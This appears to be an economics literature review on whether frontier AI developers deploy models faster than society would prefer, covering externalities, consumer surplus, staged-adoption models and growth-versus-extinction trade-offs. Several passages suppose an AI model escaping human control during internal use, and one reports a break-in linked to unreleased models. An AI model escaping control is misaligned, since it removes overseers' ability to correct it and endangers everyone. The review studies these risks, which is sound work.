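# AI Developers' Deployment Incentives and the Pace Society Would Prefer

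## What it means to deploy AI too fast

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing capability. They earn money by selling access to their models, and releasing a strong model before their rivals do can win them customers and investors. Many of the effects of a release fall on other people. Users may gain far more from a model than they pay for it, and an accident, or a criminal using the model, may hurt people who never bought anything. A company that collects only part of the gains and bears only part of the losses may therefore choose a release date that suits it but not everyone else.

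The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, discusses this as a market failure, in which private incentives do not match the socially best level of risk reduction. According to the report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms would fall on third parties. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, and it remains unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. The discussion indicates the direction of the mismatch but not its size, and it does not weigh what users lose when a good model arrives late.

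### Three speeds

People who say AI is moving too fast may mean development, deployment or diffusion. Development means making the best models more capable, whether or not anyone outside the company ever sees them. Deployment means making a model available for use, and is called internal deployment when only the developer uses it. Diffusion is the spread of a deployed technology through firms, sectors and households. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the distinction with legal work: training the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

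The gaps between these speeds are wide. Madison Mills of Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Diffusion lags behind release. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the same survey, finds that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopt more. Existing users switch to new models much faster. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of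 a new model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks.

Sales of deployed models help to pay for the next round of development, but deployment and development also compete for chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides one stock of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and quotes Anthropic's description of its own stock as "a single, fungible pool". In Gan's illustrative starting point, customers get 45% of the chips, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Suppose a regulator blocks a release and the company moves half of the customers' chips into capability research, raising its share to 72.5%. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so development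 would go about 20% faster. A limit on deployment is therefore not the same as a limit on development, though the net effect is hard to predict because a real company would also lose revenue and might buy fewer chips later.

Unreleased models can also be dangerous. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to them, including the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said. A ban on public release would keep a dangerous model away from outside criminals but would do little about a model that escapes control during training. A halt to development would still let firms keep adopting the models already on sale, with whatever effect that has on jobs.

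### What a company counts and what it leaves out

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim bears the psychological and social harm, which does not appear in the developer's accounts. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers a firm whose AI system exposes it to security breaches. Fear of a breach can lead the firm to deploy less AI than it would without that risk, but if part of the loss falls on outsiders, the firm may still deploy more than is socially best. A firm that is visibly cautious may therefore not be cautious enough. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to catastrophes, whose costs are not priced into companies' release and scaling decisions. Externalities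 can also be benefits, as when an AI model speeds up a medical discovery and patients who never used the model live longer.

Business stealing is profit that a company gains by taking customers from rivals. If a user drops one $20 chatbot subscription for another at the same price, one company gains the revenue that the other loses, and there is a net benefit only if the new chatbot is better. How much of a new model's revenue comes from business stealing has to be measured. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, Fradkin saw no matching fall in the use of comparable models, which suggests that the release generated new use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, mostly displaced Anthropic's own previous version. These results suggest that not every release mainly takes customers from competitors, but they cover only three releases on one marketplace in early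 2025 and leave out people who use ChatGPT through its own app.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would have been willing to pay for a product and what they did pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted about $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the figure to $183 billion for July 2026. Consumer revenue from these tools was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025.

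The main reason to think that companies might move too slowly is that they may have too weak a motive to hurry if they collect little of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. The estimate of AI's value to users needs careful handling, though, because it rests on what people said they would do, leaves out externalities, and is compared with revenue that excludes sales to businesses. It also measures what users would lose if every AI tool disappeared at once, whereas a six-month delay to one model deprives them only of its improvement over the models they already have.

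The hazard rate is the useful measure for disasters. It is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If an AI model running inside a company has a 1% chance each month of escaping human control, the chance of twelve safe months in a row is 0.99^12, or about 89%, which leaves about an 11% chance of disaster within the year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also uses a hazard rate and separates it by source. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model.

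Going slower spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard. Slowing down lowers total hazard only if safety research or society's defences improve enough in the meantime. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested pacing development to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

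### Too fast compared with what

The private pace is the speed of development or deployment that maximises a company's own expected profit. Whether that pace is too fast depends on the standard, and people in this debate use at least three.

The socially best pace maximises total expected welfare, counting users, workers, rivals and third parties. Economists usually have this standard in mind, but nobody can observe it. Estimating it requires the probability of accidents that have never happened, the value of benefits that have not yet arrived, and a view on how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

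The coordinated pace is the one that would maximise the companies' joint profit if one rule bound them all. Under such a rule, companies would have no reason to hurry to take business from each other, because one company's gain is another's loss. Gan uses this pace as the benchmark for a model of racing companies, but warns that it is not the social optimum because it leaves out consumer surplus and any losses beyond the companies' own stakes. Companies that set their speed together might hold back models that users badly want, as a cartel holds back supply, or they might still go too fast because most of the harm would fall on bystanders.

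Calls from inside the industry for a general slowdown are mainly evidence about the gap between the pace companies choose on their own and the pace they would choose if they could coordinate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and who urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarks on the timing. A company that would gladly slow down with everyone else but fears doing so alone might both release the model and make the statement. So might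 a company with no intention of slowing down, since the statement commits it to nothing. In either case, the release and the statement don't show what pace would be best for users and bystanders.

Another possible benchmark is the pace that most people say they want. Survey respondents may misjudge the risks or benefits, and their answers can shift with the wording. Even perfectly informed answers could differ from the socially best pace, because a poll weights everyone equally while a sum of welfare counts how much each person gains or loses. Those stakes can vary widely. In the chatbot survey, half of the users would have given up the tools for a month for about $11, while 12% turned down $500. A majority could therefore favour a delay that harms a minority more than it benefits the majority. However, polls can include people missing from market data, who buy nothing from AI companies but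 may still be exposed to their mistakes.

### A six-month delay in numbers

Suppose a company has finished a model and can release it now or test it for six more months. Waiting would cost the company $600 million in profit, of which $400 million would go to rivals. Waiting would also cost users $500 million in surplus. Testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion. The company would bear 10% of any damage, through losses such as lawsuits and lost sales.

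The company compares a loss of $600 million with a saving of $100 million and releases the model. Better tests would not change this decision, because even a procedure that removed the whole 2% risk would save the company only $200 million.

The $400 million is not a loss to society, because the rivals gain what the company loses. Waiting therefore costs society $200 million in lost profit and $500 million in lost surplus. That total of $700 million is less than the $1 billion in damage that waiting avoids, so waiting is better. The companies would not have reached that result by deciding jointly. If the rivals would bear none of the damage, the industry as a whole compares $200 million in lost profit with $100 million in damage and releases too early, just as the company does on its own.

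Now suppose the users' loss from waiting is $1.5 billion, perhaps because the model is much better at reading medical scans. Waiting costs society $1.7 billion and still saves only $1 billion, so immediate release is best, as it is whenever the users' loss exceeds $800 million. The company still releases immediately, which is now the right choice, even though it ignores the users' loss. If a law made the company pay for the whole accident, it would compare its own $600 million loss from waiting with the $1 billion saved and wrongly decide to wait. A company that pays for all the harm but collects little of the benefit can therefore release too slowly.

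These calculations assume that rivals add no risk. If the customers who switched to rivals during the delay raised the chance of an equally large accident there by 0.3 percentage points, expected damage would rise by $300 million, eliminating the advantage of waiting in the original case. The example also treats the probabilities as known, but society may learn about harms as it goes. Finally, it treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size.

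### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that frontier developers deploy AI faster than is best for society, because the harm they would not pay for and the customers they hope to take from rivals outweigh the user benefits they do not collect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this claim. In its model, competing firms deploy once the value of deployment passes a threshold. In the winner-takes-all case, the socially optimal threshold is higher than theirs by 2(1 − π)D/π, where D is the cost of ruin and π is the level of safety, with 1 meaning complete safety. The gap closes only if ruin costs nothing or safety is complete. However, the formula has no separate term for users' surplus, which reversed the answer in the example.

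In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and notes that frontier developers are under pressure to justify their valuations with ever better models. Mills also reports the contrary view that the prospect of civil or criminal liability will make companies keep their products safe.

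The hypothesis would lose its main support if companies turned out to bear most of the expected damage themselves. It would also be weaker if extra months of testing removed little risk, or if early releases brought users gains that exceeded the expected harm. Evidence that rushed products in other industries do no more damage than slow ones would weaken it too, as would a record of companies holding back profitable models when neither a regulator nor their own commercial interest required it. The accident record alone is a poor test, because in the original example 98 out of 100 immediate releases would have ended without an accident even though waiting was the better choice.

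## Models of gradual adoption when harms are unknown

Society has to decide how much of a new technology to adopt before it knows how dangerous the technology is, and it may find out only as time passes or as people use it. Economists studied this problem long before AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but an owner who clears it now cannot undo the decision. Economists call the value of the information gained by delay quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, it arises when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn by waiting, so it gives no reason to delay if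 waiting would teach nothing.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. Their model economy has many sectors, which all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, such as cyberattacks or disinformation that damages democracy. From then on, each sector that uses the new technology causes damage every year in proportion to the technology's quality. Some sectors can switch back at once and avoid the damage, but others can never switch back.

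Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ per year, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 0.05, for an average wait of 20 years. With each year that passes without a disaster, people think one is less likely to come. The believed probability, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), so a belief of 20% drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The arrival rate is the same however many sectors use the new technology, so society learns about the risk as time passes, and wider adoption doesn't speed up that learning.

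A sector should adopt when its yearly gain exceeds its expected yearly loss:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gN)]

N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The brackets contain a stuck sector's losses. The first term is the output the old technology would have kept producing. The second is the yearly damage, δN, minus the output the sector still gets, αN. Each yearly amount grows forever, at rate gO or gN, so dividing it by ρ − gO or ρ − gN gives its present value, where ρ is society's discount rate. This form of the rule assumes that damage is at least as large as output, so every sector that can leave the new technology after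 a disaster does.

### A worked case

In the paper's numerical example, the two technologies start equal. The old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. The initial chance of a disaster is 20%, half the sectors would be stuck, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

One example is a sector whose damage would be three times its output, with the old technology's output in the current year set at 100. In year 10 the new technology would produce about 106, a gain of 6. The chance of disaster has fallen to 13%, but the present value of the loss from being stuck is about 20,000, because the damage lasts forever and keeps growing. Multiplying by μλη gives an expected loss of about 66 a year, so the sector should wait. By year 35 the gain has grown to 23 and the expected loss has fallen to about the same figure, so the sector should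 adopt shortly afterwards.

When every sector follows the rule, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The first sector adopts around year 18, 29% of sectors have adopted by year 30 and 78% by year 40, and the last adopts around year 43. Adoption speeds up because expected damage is proportional to μ. When μ halves, sectors with roughly twice the net damage become safe enough to switch, so more sectors adopt with each halving than with the one before.

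Acemoglu and Lensman call this accelerating path "typically convex", but their *Online Appendix* (2024) includes an exception. When sectors differ in how well the technology suits them, instead of in how much damage they would do, learning favours adoption that slows down over time.

The most surprising result is that faster improvement can delay later adoption. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the first sector adopts earlier, around year 9, but the last waits until about year 59. From roughly year 22 onwards, the technology has fewer users than the slower-growing one would have had. This is because faster growth greatly raises the present value of a permanent loss. A loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Postponing the gains also sacrifices little when they grow almost as fast as society discounts them.

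The result requires damages that exceed output and grow with the technology's quality. If damages are smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show in the appendix that the same is true if damages are a fixed sum, but they argue that damages from AI would probably grow with its capabilities, since better language, for example, makes disinformation more persuasive. That is plausible for deliberate misuse but less obvious for a harm such as students handing in AI-written homework, where current models may already cause most of the damage. The size of the effect also depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate. If growth exceeded 4%, the total value of the future would be infinite and the model would yield no answer.

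### Why firms adopt too early

Private firms apply the same rule but count only the damage they bear, γ, not the full damage δ. In the paper's illustration, γ is the square root of δ, so a firm that does damage worth three times its output bears only about 1.7 times its output. It adopts around year 27, more than eight years too soon. The last sector adopts around year 31 instead of year 43. The most harmful sectors adopt too early by the widest margin because their firms bear the smallest share of the damage.

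However, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each firm keeps the whole value of its output as profit, so their model leaves out the consumer surplus that could make companies too slow. If a firm collects only a share s of the gain from switching, its rule is the same with γ/s in place of γ. The firm then adopts too early only if its share of the damage is smaller than its share of the gain. In the example, a firm that bears 58% of the damage and collects 50% of the gain would adopt around year 37, two years too late. Companies that develop a technology, rather than adopt it, could collect a far smaller share, given Nordhaus's estimate of about 3%. The finding that firms move too fast therefore depends on how the two shares compare, and the model does not include the firm's share of the gain.

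### One tax or separate limits

A tax on using the new technology could correct the firms' choice. The right tax for a sector equals the expected damage that its firm ignores, μλη(δ − γ)N/(ρ − gN). For the firm in the example, this is about 14% of its output in year 27, when it would first want to adopt without the tax, and 9% in year 35, the right time for it to adopt. The tax shrinks in the long run only if beliefs improve faster than the technology, because better technology means larger damages.

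A common tax on all sectors generally fails to produce the best outcome, because it delays every sector without changing the order in which they adopt. A government might still prefer one, since setting a separate tax for each sector takes detailed knowledge of the damages. Suppose that AI on social media would do damage equal to five times the sector's output, of which the platforms would bear only 1.2 times output. AI in warehouses would do damage equal to twice the sector's output, of which the warehouse firms would bear 1.8 times output. Without regulation, social media adopts around year 21 and warehouses around year 27, but the best dates are year 43 for social media and year 29 for warehouses. A common tax high enough to delay social media until year 43 would delay warehouses some 14 years too long, while one low enough to let warehouses adopt in year 29 would let social media adopt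 even earlier. A common tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that do more damage also bear more of it.

Sector-specific limits can change the order in which sectors adopt a new technology. Under what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, sectors below a damage threshold choose freely, and the rest may not use the technology until a set date. In the two-sector example, if social media use were banned until year 43, the warehouses would adopt less than two years too early and social media exactly on time. With many sectors, adoption would match the ideal timing less closely, since all sectors above the threshold share one date. In the model, a well-chosen limit still always improves on no regulation, and a limit combined with a tax does better than either alone. Regulators would need some idea of which uses are most dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman point to the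 "high risk" categories in the EU's proposed AI Act.

### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption that people will discover AI's harms just by waiting. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he argues that if harms come to light only through use, society learns little from a pause, and faster adoption can be right.

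Gans models AI adoption over two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of being harmful, and full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but also does damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Full adoption then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period. It also reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. Society then stops using AI if it is harmful and otherwise gains 1 in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the expected value. The total is 0.43, compared with zero for never starting, so society should adopt AI even though its expected harm exceeds its benefit in the first period.

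Suppose laboratory tests could reveal the same facts without anyone using the technology. Waiting for the tests would be worth 0.63, more than adopting immediately. If the tests caught only half of the harmful cases, waiting would be worth about 0.23, and immediate adoption would again be better. The tests would have to catch about 75% of harmful cases to make waiting the better choice.

All this assumes that society can stop using AI after adopting it. If adoption in the first period is permanent, the best choice at a 30% chance of harm is no adoption. At 26%, expected damage still slightly exceeds the benefit, but adopting AI in about 47% of the economy is worthwhile because of what society would learn. At 20%, the expected benefit exceeds the damage, and society should adopt AI fully if it can't expect to learn more. If it can, the best starting level falls to about 69%, because the rest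 of the economy can still avoid AI if it turns out to be harmful.

The table gives Gans's general results. An optimist is someone who, before learning more, expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more | Optimist adopts less, pessimist may adopt more |
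| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist adopts less, pessimist does not change |

*Effect of the chance to learn on early adoption, compared with having no way to learn.*

### Where the disagreement lies

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on both irreversibility and learning being independent of adoption. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero, and so would the right side of their rule. Every sector should then adopt as soon as the new technology is better. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model.

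The same dispute arose over forests and oil. Critics had pointed out that development itself can produce information. In reply, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but thought that environmental damage usually comes to light through separate research, such as biologists' studies of a forest's plants. They reduced the disagreement to two empirical questions: whether only development can produce the information, and how much development it takes.

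How much of the economy adopts can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In the 30% case, a trial in 5% of the economy that was certain to reveal any harm would be worth about 0.62, compared with 0.43 for full adoption. It would still be worth about 0.58 if the 5% could never switch back. Learning by doing then favours a small trial, with wide release only after good results. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this approach, with developers testing an algorithm on a limited scale before a regulator decides on its release. Firms face a similar choice about their own operations in the model of *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026). A firm can run a pilot at limited cost to learn how to use AI, or it can wait, which keeps its options open but means the firm learns nothing specific to its organisation.

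### What deployed AI suggests

Some harms are hard to find without wide use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary of Gans's article, lists such harms as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Gans gives the example of schools, where generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so reduce their motivation, but in the longer run may give them new, personalised ways of learning. A laboratory test could measure the direct effect but not how teachers and students adapt. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, say that scaling AI up since the 2023 call for a pause has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

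That break-in counts against Gans's argument because it involved unreleased models. A dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, can appear before any customer has access. Learning by doing also works only if people notice the harm and connect it to AI. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period, but a slow decline in what students learn might take years to show up and have several possible causes. And a catastrophe that ended human control over AI would leave no second period to apply the lesson. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for visible, limited social harms and weakest for the risks behind many calls for a pause.

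Reversibility varies just as much. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. Swapping one model for another seems easy, judging by the quick switching on OpenRouter, but giving up AI altogether may be harder. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, using a theoretical model in which reliance on AI erodes people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems and can push that ability past a point of collapse. The model is not evidence that such a collapse is happening. The chatbot survey described earlier gives little sign that the typical user is dependent, though a minority refused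 even the largest sum offered.

Gans expects AI's effects to be hard to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, to identify harms while they can still be limited. In practice, this is much closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption than one would expect from the argument for acceleration. The two proposals still differ on whether to spend the early years waiting or running trials.

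Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows further warming. If an AI model would speed up the discovery of a treatment, patients who die during a delay cannot benefit from later adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, a sector that waits loses only some output in the meantime.

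Learning also creates an externality. When one country adopts AI and discovers a harm, other countries can learn from its experience, so Gans expects countries to do too little of this learning. Gans also cites an earlier version of Guerreiro and colleagues' work, which found that private incentives to learn about AI's harms are generally weaker than social ones. A company might therefore release a model too early and still study its effects too little.

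### The unmeasured numbers

No one has measured the parameters these questions depend on. Acemoglu and Lensman take their growth and interest rates from data and forecasts. They set the initial chance of disaster at double the 10% median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts. They assume the range of damages, the 20-year average wait and the 50% chance of being stuck. Using other values in their rule moves the dates by decades when the new technology grows at 2.6%.

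| Assumption changed | First sector adopts | Last sector adopts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| Initial chance of disaster is 10%, not 20% | Year 12 | Year 32 |
| 10% of sectors would be stuck, not 50% | Year 6 | Year 22 |
| 90% of sectors would be stuck, not 50% | Year 24 | Year 52 |
| Average wait for a disaster is 5 years, not 20 | Year 13 | Year 21 |

If a disaster would probably arrive within five years, a decade without one is strong evidence that none is coming. This explains the last row, even though a disaster that would arrive sooner is more dangerous in any given year.

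About 18% of US firms use AI less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas under the paper's original parameter values, the best path has no sector adopting it for 18 years. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a sector in the model switches to AI completely, while a firm in the survey may use it for only one task. Still, either adoption has been much faster than the best path or those parameter values are badly wrong, and the model alone cannot be used to determine which.

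Gans's model also lacks estimates of how much use it takes to expose a harm and how many harms laboratory tests miss, and the choice between adopting and waiting depends on both. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the value of a pause as time to build protection is uncertain too.

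Estimates of the value of waiting are scarce even in environmental economics, where the idea is 50 years old. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, giving up the chance to learn for another year reduced what respondents would pay by more than 75%. Comparable work on AI could start by estimating how often organisations that drop an AI system manage to return to their old methods, and how many people have to use a harmful system before anyone notices the harm.

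## Models that set growth against catastrophe and job loss

Even someone who knew exactly how dangerous AI was, and which jobs it would replace, would still have to decide how fast to develop it. Faster progress brings higher incomes, and perhaps longer lives, sooner. It may also cause extinction, or put people out of work before they can find new jobs. Economists and philosophers have modelled both trade-offs, and their answers depend heavily on whose welfare they count.

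### How much risk extra income is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person at rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the yearly utility of consuming c, and death has a utility of zero, the best T maximises

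e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c) in expected utility. It adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. Society should stop when the two are equal, which means

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from another year is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

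At a risk of 1% a year, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich they are. v then takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times as rich and society has run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years.

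Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about the pace. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with average American consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept 4%, and someone with twice as much would accept only 0.8%.

In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and they would accept less risk.

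### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite, both with and without a halved death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
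|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

*Highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's second model.*

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth adds little because utility is already near its ceiling, but extra years of life have no such limit. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1%, so a constant yearly utility of 1 has a present value of 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. In exchange for that gain, society could take a 25% risk of losing everything and still break even, before counting any extra income.

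Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

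These high thresholds apply to an AI that raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, not to an ordinary release of a better chatbot. They also depend on the assumption that society could not get the same medical progress from a safer, more specialised system.

Jones leaves out safety research but notes that delay may be best as long as it can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), adds the option of a pause, and after a 2025 correction to its code, some pause is best for certain parameter values. Jones took up spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), but the earlier paper's figures already suggest that the right amount to spend could be large. If a 40-year-old American's life is worth $10 million, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years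 of consumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also find that society should spend heavily on reducing the risk, and in some cases should not build transformative AI at all.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In Jones's models, a society without AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If technology stopped improving and the existing technologies posed a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and would almost certainly die out eventually. Long-term survival would then require reaching a safer level of technology.

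Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 30 years and has a hazard rate of 1% a year. The chance of surviving it is about 74%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 15 years and the chance rises to 86%. In general, the total state hazard is the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels.

Wealth adds a second reason for speed. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and their lives more, so they are willing to give up more income for safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk "Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution and income.

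The argument is weaker for step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, going through the dangerous stage twice as fast means 15 years at 2% instead of 30 years at 1%, and the chance of survival stays at 74%. If the hazard grows with the square of speed, it rises to 4% a year and the chance of survival falls to 55%. Faster progress can also be disastrous if safety rules improve on a fixed timetable, because technology may advance faster than the rules.

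Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that even someone who cares only about survival should want faster AI development if three conditions hold: AI speeds up technology broadly, the hazard rises not much more than proportionally with speed, and policymakers balance consumption against safety well. The market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe casts doubt on the third condition. The conclusion also has no bearing on how strictly to regulate deployment at a given level of development, so it doesn't justify releasing a particular model early. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* adds that there is usually a safest growth rate, which is above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

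### The people who would die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and compares them to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch it immediately or never, launching it lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

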